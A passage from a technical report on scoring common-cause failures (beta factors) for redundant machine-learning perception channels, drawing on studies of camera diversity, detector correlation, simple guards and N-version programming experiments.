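The same layout gets the best possible grade for hardware separation and the second-worst for input similarity. If all eight processors shared one input, the software item would rise to 23,976 points and beta to 0.568. Shorthill and colleagues give the same beta to the two processors within a division because those two share their inputs.

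The method adds the betas of every group a processor belongs to. One processor shares 42.9% of its software failures with all seven others and another 56.8% with its partner in the same division. Only 0.3% of its software failures affect it alone, compared with about 83% of its hardware failures.

These figures are for conventional software in industrial controllers. Shorthill and colleagues limit the method to similar components and leave non-identical ones to future work, so it does not yet cover two different networks. Bao and colleagues say that nobody has thoroughly validated the method, because software failure data are lacking, and they recommend that a group of experts do the scoring. A study of digital control systems that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission commissioned in 2024 may provide better data, but the study was unfinished when Ma and colleagues described it in July 2026.

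Some scoring also still relies on physical separation. In a second case, on a control-room display system, Bao and colleagues give Input Similarity an A because the racks of the two divisions "are physically isolated". The grade may be correct if both divisions receive the same inputs, but isolation doesn't justify it under the new guide. An assessor should instead record the sources of each channel's data.

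### Why counting sources fails for cameras

Suppose two pedestrian detectors use separate cameras of the same model, mounted side by side. There are two sources for two components, so R is 1 and the grade is at least D. The item's contribution to beta falls from 0.240 to 0.001. Yet both cameras record the same pedestrian, in the same light, from almost the same angle.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how much such a camera helps. They mounted five identical cameras on the front of a simulated car, one in the centre and the others 0.3 or 0.6 metres to either side, and ran the same detector on each. For comparison, they ran up to five different detectors on the centre camera's images. They define coverage as the share of objects, including false detections, for which at least one version is right.

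| Number of versions | Coverage, same detector with more cameras | Coverage, same camera with more detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.904 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.932 |
| 4 | 0.886 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 0.903 | 0.956 |

The first version is wrong about 19.4% of the time. With a second camera, both versions are wrong in 15.5% of cases, about 80% of the original errors. With a second detector on the same image instead, both are wrong in 9.6% of cases, or about half of the original errors. Five cameras with one detector cover about as many errors as one camera with two detectors.

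The 80% is only a rough estimate of beta. False detections by a new version increase the total number of objects, which makes coverage look better than it is. But Nagao and Machida treated the centre camera's view as correct, so the side cameras scored lower partly because objects appeared in slightly different places. The simulation probably also omits some faults that a second real camera would help with, such as dirt on one lens. Even so, a drop of about a fifth is very far from the 99% in the scoring guide.

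Another weakness of the guide is that it counts *immediate* sources. Suppose one camera sends its images to two separate processing units, each of which feeds one detector. Under a literal reading of the rule, the pair has two sources and scores a D, even though every image comes from the same lens. An assessor therefore needs to trace each input back to the sensor and then ask what the sensors observe.

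How much a second input helps depends on what caused the first failure:

| Second input | Failures it may prevent | Failures likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the same data stream | None in the learned function | All |
| Same type of camera, a short distance away | Dirt on one lens, some borderline detections | Darkness, fog, unfamiliar objects |
| Same type of camera, from a very different position | A pedestrian hidden behind a parked car, glare from one direction | Darkness, fog, objects unfamiliar from any angle |
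| Same camera, a moment later | Flicker, motion blur, brief obstruction | Anything that lasts until the vehicle must brake |

Waiting for another image also uses up braking distance. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in half a second. The second image is therefore useful only if it differs from the first in the way that matters, and soon enough for the car to act on it. (Sensors that work on different physical principles change the input more, and the checklist scores them under diverse technology.)

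Small changes to an image can work well on easy tasks. The Laboratory for System Dependability's *N-version Machine Learning System* page, from Fumio Machida's group at the University of Tsukuba, describes a test with 980 handwritten zeros. A single network got three wrong. When the group added noise or rotated the images slightly, there was only one digit that the network got wrong every time. A difference of two errors is too small to support much of a conclusion, and recognizing a slightly tilted zero is much easier than recognizing a wheelchair user who resembles nothing in the training data.

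### Modelling the input and the network separately

The adapted Humphreys table adds the items together, which is a deeper problem than its way of counting sources. Two identical networks with identical inputs should have a beta of 1, but the table gives 0.568 when the other items have their reactor-trip grades. Good testing and a strong safety culture may make both networks fail less often, but they cannot make one copy succeed where the other fails.

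Shorthill and colleagues chose addition because the main alternative, multiplying 19 separate scores, lets a single good score offset 18 bad ones. If 18 defences each score a nearly worthless 0.99 and the last scores 0.1, beta is 0.083.

A better approach is to model how the inputs and the networks interact. In a model from 2019, Machida, in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, uses two quantities, written here as *a* and *b* to avoid confusion with the beta factor:

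- *a* is the overlap between the networks' errors. It is the number of inputs on which both fail, divided by the number on which the more accurate one fails.
- *b* is the overlap between the inputs. It is the probability that a network fails on the second input, given that it failed on the first.

With one network and two inputs, *b* is simply the beta factor. Let f₁ and f₂ be the failure probabilities of the two networks, with f₁ no larger than f₂. If the pair fails only when both outputs are wrong, then

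Two networks, one input: P(both fail) = a f₁

One network, two inputs: P(both fail) = b f₁

Two networks, two inputs: P(both fail) = [ab + (1 − b)(f₂ − a f₁)/(1 − f₁)] f₁

The last formula covers two possibilities after the first network fails. With probability *b*, the second input is also one that the first network would get wrong, and the second network then fails with probability *a*. Otherwise, the second input is one that the first network would get right, and the fraction gives the second network's chance of failing on such inputs. (Machida also prints a shorter expression for the reliability of this arrangement, but it does not follow from the formula and gives different results.)

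Machida's example sets both failure probabilities at 0.2. The table below uses an *a* of 0.5.

| Input overlap *b* | One network, two inputs | Two networks, one input | Two networks, two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (independent) | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.040 |
| 0.4 | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.055 |
| 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.100 | 0.085 |
| 1 (no useful difference) | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Giving the second network its own camera reduces joint failures only from 10% to 8.5% when *b* is 0.8, which is close to the rough figure for neighbouring cameras. When *b* is 0.4, it almost halves them.

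Separate inputs can even make joint failure more likely. If *a* is zero, the networks never fail on the same input, so a pair that shares one input never fails together. If they get different inputs, each may receive one that it fails on, and with a *b* of 0.4 they fail together 3% of the time. When both networks have the same failure probability, separate inputs help only if *a* is larger than that probability, that is, if their errors overlap more than chance would predict. This is probably true of most real pairs, because networks tend to fail on the same inputs.

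The University of Tsukuba says that Machida's later journal paper found that combining different networks with different inputs was the most stable choice under generally assumed conditions. That is reasonable advice for a designer, but an assessor can't use it to decide how many points a particular pair deserves.

The 2019 model is also likely to be optimistic about two networks with two inputs. If the first network would get the second input right, the model treats that input as a typical easy one for the second network. But that input still shows the scene the first network got wrong a moment earlier or from half a metre away. A pedestrian at dusk whom the first network only just detects from the second camera is harder to detect than the average pedestrian, so the second network will probably fail more often than the formula predicts.

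Measuring the overlap is therefore safer than inferring it from the number of sensors. A developer can record both inputs on the same drives, run one network on both recordings and calculate *b*, the fraction of failures on the first input that recur on the second. Each encounter with a pedestrian should count once, because successive video frames are nearly identical. Even 100 failures give only a moderately precise estimate. If 80 of them recur, the 95% confidence interval for *b* runs from about 71% to 87%.

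A scoring item for separate inputs could then award the fraction 1 − *b* of its maximum points. Two copies of one data stream would score zero, however far apart the computers are. A second camera like the one in Nagao and Machida's simulation would score about a fifth of the maximum.

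## Scoring diverse technology: which differences between models count

A relay and a processor can each shut a valve, but few events disable both. A relay fails when its contacts weld together, its coil burns out or its spring weakens. A processor fails when its program contains a fault or a stray voltage pulse corrupts its memory, and that pulse does not move the relay's metal arm. Annex D therefore gives 7 points for pairing electronics with relays.

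Smith's BETAPLUS gives a pair of channels more points the less their technologies have in common. In the table from *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, an electronic channel beside a mechanical or pneumatic one gets up to 100 points in one column. Electronics or a processor beside relays gets up to 90, and a processor beside hard-wired electronics up to 70. The machinery standard ISO 13849-1, as reproduced in Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines*, gives 20 points for diversity and 15 for separation. Rausand and Lundteigen note in their lecture slides, *Chapter 10. Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, that some industries avoid diversity because it makes maintenance errors more likely.

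For a learned function, the counterpart of a hardware failure mechanism such as contact welding is a kind of input that the network gets wrong. A difference between two models therefore deserves points only if it changes which inputs they get wrong. Existing checklists do not cover this. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) presents an extended checklist that includes a question on whether the channels run separately developed embedded software. The answer could be yes even for two networks that miss the same pedestrians.

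### Early lists of differences

The first proposals for learned components date from 2020 to 2023. The most specific is a table in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme on dependable learning. The first two columns below follow that table, and the third applies the test of hard inputs to each row.

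| Difference between channels | Faults it addresses | Does it change which inputs are hard? |
|---|---|---|
| Training dataset | Corrupted training data, noise | Only if the datasets cover different conditions |
| Kind of model, such as a decision tree and a neural network | Weaknesses of one kind of model | Often, but by an unpredictable amount |
| Implementation in different software frameworks | Faults in the framework | No |
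| Inputs from different sensor chains | Local weaknesses of the component | Yes, if the sensors respond to different things |
| Hardware | Hardware failures | No |

Delseny and colleagues offered the table as a proposal and listed assessing dissimilarity as an open challenge. They also pointed out that engineers mostly use machine learning where no conventional method performs as well, so a really different second solution may not exist.

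Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, distinguish function-level diversity, where components use different kinds of input, from design-level diversity, where they differ in model, training data and development team. They recommend at least three components because ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, treats three or more independent faults as safe and requires no measures against them. They suggest that wrong outputs from three learned components might count as such faults, provided the components work independently.

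That condition is hard to meet. Nagao and Machida tested every pair and trio from a pool of seven detectors on images from one simulated camera. In their best pair, both detectors were wrong in 7.1% of cases. When they added the most helpful third detector, all three were wrong in 5.4% of cases. A third detector that erred independently of the other two, about a fifth of the time, would have lowered the figure to about 1.4%.

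In *On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems*, Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023) also argue that redundant and diverse networks can help reconcile deep learning with functional safety standards. The 2026 figures partly support this argument, since a different second network does catch errors, but they do not support treating the networks as independent.

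### Putting the differences on one scale

A correlation coefficient, ρ, makes different pairs easier to compare. It is 0 if two channels fail together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always fail together. For two channels that each fail with probability p,

P(both fail) = p² + ρ p(1 − p)

Dividing by p gives the implied beta factor:

β = p + ρ(1 − p)

For accurate channels p is tiny, so β nearly equals ρ. If each channel fails on one input in a thousand and ρ is 0.4, then β is about 40%.

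Nagao and Machida's results are enough to estimate ρ. Take YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, two members of a popular family of fast detectors. Both were wrong in 14.5% of cases and at least one was wrong in 23.2%. Adding these and halving the sum gives an average error rate of 18.8%. Treating the two as equally accurate,

ρ = (0.145 − 0.188²) / (0.188 − 0.188²) = 0.72

The table uses the same calculation for their other pairs. It uses a version for unequal failure rates for Cao and colleagues' counts of missed objects. The first row comes from Meding and colleagues, who used an equivalent scale. The figure for separate training data is from *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), which reports tests on simple networks.

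| Difference | What the researchers compared | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting point and other settings | Variants of one small image classifier | About 0.7 |
| Version within one family | Three pairs of YOLO detectors | 0.68–0.72 |
| Architecture | 18 pairs of detectors from different families | 0.20–0.64 |
| Training objective | RetinaNet and FCOS, which share a type of backbone | 0.41 |
| Training data and architecture together | Simple networks using the same sensor's data | Hard to get below 0.5 |
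| Sensing principle | Camera and LiDAR, objects within 10 m | 0.16 |
| Sensing principle | Camera and LiDAR, objects beyond 50 m | 0.51 |

The rows come from different tasks, so small differences between them mean little. Nagao and Machida also counted false detections, which two networks are probably less likely to share than missed objects, so ρ may be higher for missed pedestrians alone. Their detectors were wrong about a fifth of the time, and the same ρ may not hold for networks accurate enough to brake a car.

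### Seed, architecture and training objective

A new random seed deserves no points. It only draws another network from the same development process, so the same inputs stay hard.

Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tested equally minor changes on images of handwritten digits. Changing the order of the training images did not affect the output. They also compared two versions of a fully connected network, one storing its intermediate values with one bit and the other with two. The versions were wrong on 1.60% and 1.51% of the test images, and gave the same wrong digit on 1.12%. Each version therefore shared at least 70% of its errors with the other.

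Using different architectures helps more, but how much depends on the pair. In Nagao and Machida's tests, YOLOv8n had a ρ of 0.33 with FCOS and 0.64 with SSD. Both differ in design from YOLO, yet the ρ with SSD was nearly as high as with another YOLO model. FCOS and SSD together had the lowest ρ of all, 0.20. An assessor who awarded a fixed number of points for "different architecture" would have given all three pairs the same score.

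How the system combines the outputs also matters. YOLOv8n alone scored 0.522 for mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, and FCOS alone scored 0.570. Together they scored 0.585 when the system kept every object that either network found, but only 0.522 when both had to agree. A braking function that requires both detectors to agree loses most of the benefit of diversity, because it ignores any object that one of them misses.

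There is little evidence on how much the training objective matters. RetinaNet and FCOS both used a ResNet-50 backbone, the part of a detector that extracts features from the image, but they learn to place boxes differently. RetinaNet adjusts preset boxes, while FCOS estimates the distance from a point to each edge of the object. Their ρ was 0.41, compared with 0.51 for RetinaNet and YOLOv8n, which have different backbones. Changing what a network learns to predict may therefore matter as much as changing its backbone, but this is only one comparison, and other parts of these detectors also differ.

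### Separate training data as a scoring item

Two random halves of one dataset contain the same conditions in the same proportions. If only one image in 10,000 shows a wheelchair user, that is true of both halves, and networks trained on them will both have difficulty with wheelchair users. This limits the value of separate datasets as evidence of diversity, even though they are easy to document and sound similar to separate designers.

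Splitting the data also leaves each network with less to learn from. Doran and Reif trained two copies of a convolutional network on 30,000 digits each. Alone, the copies were right on 99.42% and 99.56% of the test images, and adding their outputs together gave 99.57%. One copy trained on all 60,000 digits did at least as well, at 99.58%, with half the computing.

Models trained on data from different conditions, such as Nordic winters and southern Europe, can fail on different inputs, but withholding data from one channel to keep it different is usually a mistake. Suppose a detector misses 10% of wheelchair users if its training data included enough of them, and 50% if not. If the misses are otherwise unrelated, 1% of wheelchair users will be missed by both detectors when both were trained on enough of these images. That rises to 5% when only one was, so the developer should give the images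 to both.

A scoring item for training data should therefore require a list of hazardous conditions and the number of examples of each in both datasets. A condition that is rare in both is a shared weakness, whoever collected the data. A random split should earn no points. Two datasets can earn some points if each covers the important conditions well and they come from different places, cameras and labelling teams. Separate labelling protects against a mistake that one dataset would pass to both networks, such as a rule that people on scooters are not pedestrians. Such a mistake matches corruption, the fault that Delseny and colleagues list beside training data in their table.

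If the assessor can test both finished networks on the same inputs, the measured ρ already includes the effects of seed, architecture, objective and data. The sheet can then award the fraction 1 − ρ of the points for model diversity, with no extra points for individual differences. Before that test, the ranking only helps in choosing which pair to build.

### Different sensing principles

The strongest form of diversity under the hardware item is to measure with two different physical principles, such as pressure and temperature. The equivalent in a vehicle is to pair a camera with radar or LiDAR. A camera records light from other sources, while radar and LiDAR send out their own signals and measure what returns, so darkness impairs the camera but not the others.

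*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) makes the optimistic case for diverse sensors. Its target is one accident from sensing mistakes per billion hours, and testing a whole system to that level would mean recording data from 3.3 million cars for a year. If the sensors fail independently, developers can test each one to a much lower standard and multiply the failure probabilities. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, whereas a camera handles those objects well but struggles in bad weather. Fog affects both camera and LiDAR, but the paper argues that they fail in different ways: the camera misses a real object, while LiDAR reports a false one because particles in the air reflect its beam.

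*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) uses the same multiplication, giving two sensing channels a joint failure probability of p². It also counts a system that merges camera, radar and LiDAR into one model of the scene as a single channel with overlapping sensors, because the merged model may need all three. An assessor should give the sensing-principle points only if each channel can trigger the safe action without the other's data.

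Cao and colleagues' counts contradict the assumption of independence, at least for camera and LiDAR, and ρ rises with distance. A distant pedestrian covers few pixels and returns few laser points, and a partly hidden pedestrian is similarly difficult for both sensors. Fog may produce false objects in LiDAR data, but LiDAR can still miss the objects that the camera misses.

More recent work is also cautious. According to the 2025 *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, different sensing principles can reduce but not eliminate the common factors behind poor performance, such as a truck's length, which can make the truck hard to track. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* notes that radar can keep measuring distance when the sun blinds a camera, but that software faults before the sensor data are merged, such as frozen or delayed frames, can defeat the redundancy.

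A difference in sensing principle still ranks above any difference between networks that share a camera, because it changes the information each network receives. The points should depend on the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system has to work. Pairing a camera with LiDAR should earn more points for a delivery robot that needs to see 10 metres ahead than for a truck on a motorway.

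### A simple checker beside a learned channel

The closest counterpart to a relay beside a processor is a conventional program beside a network. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised 2025) recommends this kind of asymmetric pair. The learned channel does the difficult work, and a simple guard overrides it if it is about to do something unsafe. The paper's example is an unmanned aircraft that must stay within a set area. A conventional navigation system can check the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, however the learned controller behaves.

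They prefer this arrangement to two diverse networks because it is not feasible to confirm that two networks fail independently, and developers keep finding difficult cases as they collect more data. A guard can be small enough for engineers to analyse completely, so the safety argument does not rely on independence.

Suppose the learned channel fails on a fraction p of inputs, and let q be the probability that the guard contains any fault at all. If the guard has no faults, the two never fail together. If it does have one, they fail together at most as often as the learned channel fails. Provided that a fault in the guard says nothing about how good the network is,

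P(both fail) ≤ p × q

This limit has no covariance term, unlike the formulas for two networks. In the earlier worked example, each detector failed on 0.51% of inputs, and two from the same process failed together on 0.25%. If one detector is instead paired with a guard that engineers are 99% sure is free of faults, the limit on joint failure is 0.0051%, about fifty times lower.

But the guard must cover every kind of failure for that limit to apply. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) notes that a monitor simpler than the main channel can detect only some of its errors. If c is the fraction of the network's dangerous failures that the guard is designed to catch, the implied beta is at most

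β = (1 − c) + c q

With q at 1%, a guard that covers 60% of failures gives a beta of up to 41%, no better than many pairs of networks in the table. A guard that covers 90% gives a beta of up to 11%. The points for a simple checker should therefore depend mainly on its coverage, c. The assessor can estimate c by replaying recorded failures of the learned channel and counting how many the guard would have stopped.

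The recommendation agrees with the earlier proposals. Delseny and colleagues suggest pairing a conventional program for safety with a learned one for performance. Morikawa and Matsubara note that the safety requirement can be assigned to an independent monitor, so that the learned component has no safety requirement.

### Where a simple checker is not available

Many tasks have no such checker. A conventional program can tell whether an aircraft has left an area, but to tell whether a traffic light is red it must first find the light in the image. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this objection. A guard on a car's steering and braking needs an accurate picture of the surroundings, which usually comes from a learned component. If that component misses a pedestrian, a guard that uses the same picture will allow the car to hit her.

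A car can have a guard that works directly from radar or LiDAR and brakes for anything solid ahead, but this covers only part of the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study of 5.9 million crashes by human drivers that needed 37 categories to classify them. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency braking had some effect on rear-end collisions and none on sideways collisions at junctions. Frequent hard braking also creates risks, and the guard may brake sharply for an obstacle it cannot identify, such as a cardboard box that the learned main system has correctly recognised and is preparing to drive over.

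Designers can sometimes change the task instead. A shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not need to recognise other road users, so a simple guard can cover most of its hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby also propose several guards for narrower conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in slow traffic. Another program would then have to recognise the conditions reliably and choose the guard.

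A LiDAR channel often contains a learned detector, as it did in Cao and colleagues' measurements, so it may not be a simple checker. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The radar's classifier had labelled her a vehicle 5.6 seconds before the impact. The LiDAR's classifier then switched between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", and the software never established where she was going. The sensors worked on different principles and had detected her for several seconds. A check for solid objects would not have needed to classify her, but it would still have had to judge whether she was moving into the car's path.

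The assessor should trace the LiDAR data to the brake. If any part of that path was trained on data, the channel can score points for its sensing principle but not for being a simple checker.

A learned monitor is an alternative where no conventional monitor will work. Zimmermann and Holzbach (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compare a detector's internal features with those of a foundation model, a large network trained for general use. If the two disagree, the monitor rejects the image. On a standard set of photographs, the share of people that the detector found in the accepted images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%, at a false positive rate of 5%. The detector still missed 15.5% of the people in the accepted images, and the vehicle needs a safe response to every rejected image. The monitor receives the same image as the detector, so an assessor should score it as a second network,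 based on the failures it catches in tests.

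## Scoring independent design teams

Annex D gives a pair of channels only 2 points for having different designers who did not communicate. The award is probably small because the annex covers random hardware failures, and using different designers does little to prevent failures such as a cracked solder joint.

Outside the annex, slides from The 61508 Association (2023) note that a plant's control system and its separate safety system are likely to have different vendors and design teams, and treat this as some assurance against common-cause failures. Every failure of a trained network is systematic, so the item could deserve more than 2 points for learned channels, depending on how often separate teams make the same mistakes.

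### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes the best-known test. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write the same program. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Students could consult reference books but not each other. If a student's question exposed a flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer.

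Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, so that the tests would not filter the same faults out of all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a reference program. Any difference counted as a failure.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, compared with the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

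Putting the programmers on opposite sides of the country did not prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. Fewer than one shared failure would be expected by chance. The Irvine program failed 936 times in total, so beta for this pair is 100% when measured from the Virginia program and 35% when measured from the Irvine one. This pair is among the most extreme, and many other pairs never failed together.

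Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed these faults on gaps in the students' mathematics and did not think the specification was ambiguous.

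They limited their conclusion to this one application and did not say that redundant programs are useless. Grouping the programs in threes with majority voting cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped originate the method, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for several years. This section takes their arguments from quotations in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written by their opponents, Knight and Leveson.

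The critics said that classroom programmers had followed a casual process and tested too little, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates had been published. In one of those experiments, the average program failed on 27% of the 100 test cases, although the cases may have been deliberately difficult.

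The critics also cited a UCLA project in which six teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical. This is weak evidence of independence, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. Knight and Leveson found no published test of independence for that project. They also argued that its specification, which was 64 pages long while theirs was six, prescribed algorithms and so made the programs more alike.

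NASA then led a study of 20 programs from four universities, run on 921,000 inputs, and according to the reply, its results also contradicted independence. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part, and he and Knight are both co-authors of the published version, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). This strongly supports Knight and Leveson on the narrow question of independence. The critics could still be right that a stricter process reduces shared faults, but nobody had tested that in a controlled experiment, and all these studies used students.

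### Programming-contest entries

Twenty-seven programs are too few to show how much a typical pair gains. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, studied 36,123 programs written for one specification and then 89,402 programs written for sixty specifications. The programs came from the Online Judge, a contest website with entrants worldwide, most of whom had presumably never met. Pairing programs in different programming languages helped only slightly more than pairing programs in the same language.

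In his thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), van der Meulen reports that for reliable programs, a pair failed on average about a hundred times less often than a single program, which corresponds to a beta of about 1%. If the two programs failed independently, the advantage would be larger, such as 10,000-fold for programs that each fail once in 10,000 demands.

Unreliable programs failed almost independently, but the faults became more correlated as reliability rose. One possible reason, suggested earlier by Knight and Leveson, is that testing removes the unusual mistakes first and leaves the common ones. This matters for safety functions because their channels have already been extensively tested.

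A beta of 1% is far lower than the detector comparisons in the previous section would suggest, since ρ there was mostly between 0.2 and 0.7. The contest programs were short, at most a few hundred lines, and each task had a clear right answer. Many of the errors were also made by only one or a few programmers, whereas detectors tend to fail on the same hard images. For one simple contest problem, 8,069 incorrect first attempts produced 1,012 different patterns of failure, although a few patterns were much more common than the others.

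### What two training teams can share without speaking

Two teams that train pedestrian detectors may use the same public datasets, pretrained weights, benchmarks and labelling rules without ever communicating. If the pretrained network was trained on photographs with few wheelchair users, both teams start with a model that is weak at detecting them. If both teams keep whichever model scores best on the same benchmark, neither has a reason to fix a weakness that the benchmark does not cover. An assessor who asks only whether the teams communicated will not discover these shared sources of weakness.

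*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI models that write and check software. IEEE 1012, a standard for verification, defines independence as technical, managerial and financial. Two organisations can meet all three conditions and still license the same model or train on the same public code. Ghanem lists six things they may share, including data, model ancestry and tools, and notes that choosing a different vendor addresses only some of them.

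### Developer identity as a proxy

Most of the direct evidence on models from different developers comes from language models. These produce text or code, whereas a detector locates objects in an image, so the results apply only indirectly to perception channels.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites earlier findings that models from different leading laboratories choose the same wrong answers more often than their separate error patterns would predict. The paper's own study covers 38 models and ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs of models scored around 0.14 for giving the same wrong answer. The pairs whose writing differed most in structure still averaged 0.086. Part of this excess agreement may come from questions that are hard for every model,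 which the chance level does not fully account for.

In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) tested models from five companies on 500 everyday calculations, and the models got between 45% and 63% right. The correlation between two models' records of right and wrong answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. This is the same measure as ρ, and most of the range falls within the 0.20 to 0.64 range for detectors with different architectures.

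The highest correlation, 0.65, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which come from separate companies in the United States and China. Given their error rates, this means that Claude was wrong on about 88% of the questions that DeepSeek got wrong, compared with 55% of all questions.

Some of the overlap in the models' errors may come from how the answers were marked. One question asks for a puppy's adult weight, and the answer key divides its current weight by its age in weeks and multiplies by 52. Any model that used another rule of thumb would be marked wrong. Herambourg and colleagues emphasise that the overlap is only partial, so one model can sometimes correct another.

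Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much this helps. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. After discarding programs that failed three basic tests, the researchers formed groups and took the majority result on each remaining test. A group succeeded on a problem only if the majority passed every test. The researchers then divided each group's actual gain over its average member by the gain expected if failures were independent.

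| How the group was formed | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 43% | 44% |
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| At least two models | 44% | 44% |
| Same programming language | 37% | 37% |
| At least two languages | 44% | 44% |

Across all groups of five, reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91, compared with roughly 0.95 expected under independence. Using more than one model achieved nearly twice as much of the possible gain as using one model repeatedly, so the choice of model matters. But even the best pair of models, at 0.97, was less reliable than its stronger member alone, at 0.98.

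The comparison is between models, not companies. Both models in that best pair came from OpenAI, and several of the others also shared a developer. The least correlated pair came from OpenAI and Google, but one pair is not enough to tell how much of the difference was due to the companies.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent system and only slightly less often, in 55%, of pairs from different systems. Many programs made the same geometrical error of computing the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

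Majority voting among three of these programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Much of this reduction came from outvoting one very poor program. Without that program, the single-program average would have been about 173. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs.

It is unclear whether more capable models fail together more often. Ghanem cites a study by Goel and colleagues in which errors became more correlated as models became more capable. Nogueira and colleagues found that more capable models had more distinctive failures. The studies used different tasks and measures, so an assessor should not assume that either trend holds for detectors.

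### What separate teams still prevent

Separate teams defend against mistakes that only one team makes. In the 1986 experiment, one student forgot to set a function's result on one path through the code, which caused 607 failures. Another typed the wrong index in a list of coordinates, which caused 1,297 failures. A perception team can make similar slips, such as swapping the height and width of an image, and a second team is unlikely to make the same one in the same place.

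The same applies to a team that misreads a clear requirement or misapplies a labelling rule. The protection is weaker if the requirement is ambiguous. In his thesis, van der Meulen cites Peter Bishop's review of earlier experiments. Bishop found that many faults were similar and that the main cause was the specification or its interpretation. If a requirement says "pedestrian" without mentioning people on scooters, two careful teams may both leave them out.

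Joint tests may not reveal such an omission. If the test labels also leave out people on scooters, the test will count both detectors as correct when they ignore a scooter rider. The team item is therefore useful even when an assessor has measured ρ.

### Rewording the item

The question about communication could become:

*Who interpreted the requirements, wrote the labelling rules and wrote the code for each channel, and what did both teams take from the same source?*

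The assessor can then score each shared source under the item it affects.

| Shared source | What it can pass to both channels | Where to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation of the requirements | The same misreading | Team item |
| Labelling rules or labelling firm | The same wrong or missing labels | Team item |
| Data-processing code | The same defect | Team item |
| Public datasets | The same rare conditions | Model diversity |
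| Pretrained weights | The same initial weaknesses | Model diversity |
| Benchmark for choosing models | Weaknesses that the benchmark does not cover | Model diversity |

The maximum can stay at 2 points, with one for separate interpretation and labelling and one for separate code. The last three rows earn no points here because the measured ρ already covers them. There is also no good evidence for a larger award. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence between separately written programs at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

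The new wording also drops the ban on communication. Teams should tell each other about hazards they discover, such as a type of wheelchair that one detector misses, because both detectors need to handle them. But they should keep their code and interpretations of the requirements separate. Knight and Leveson did something similar when they sent every student corrections to the specification.

Suppose two suppliers have never met and wrote their own code, but both hired the same labelling firm and used its standard rules. They would earn 2 points under the original question and 1 under the new one. To earn the other point, one supplier could have different people write new rules from the requirements and relabel its training images. Comparing the two sets of labels would also show where the rules differ, so someone could check those cases against the requirements before either detector is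 used on the road.

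## Scoring staggered testing and maintenance

Staggering guards against faults that appear once the system is in service, while separate teams guard against mistakes during development. For example, a plant tests one channel every January and the other every July, instead of both in January, so each still has one test a year.

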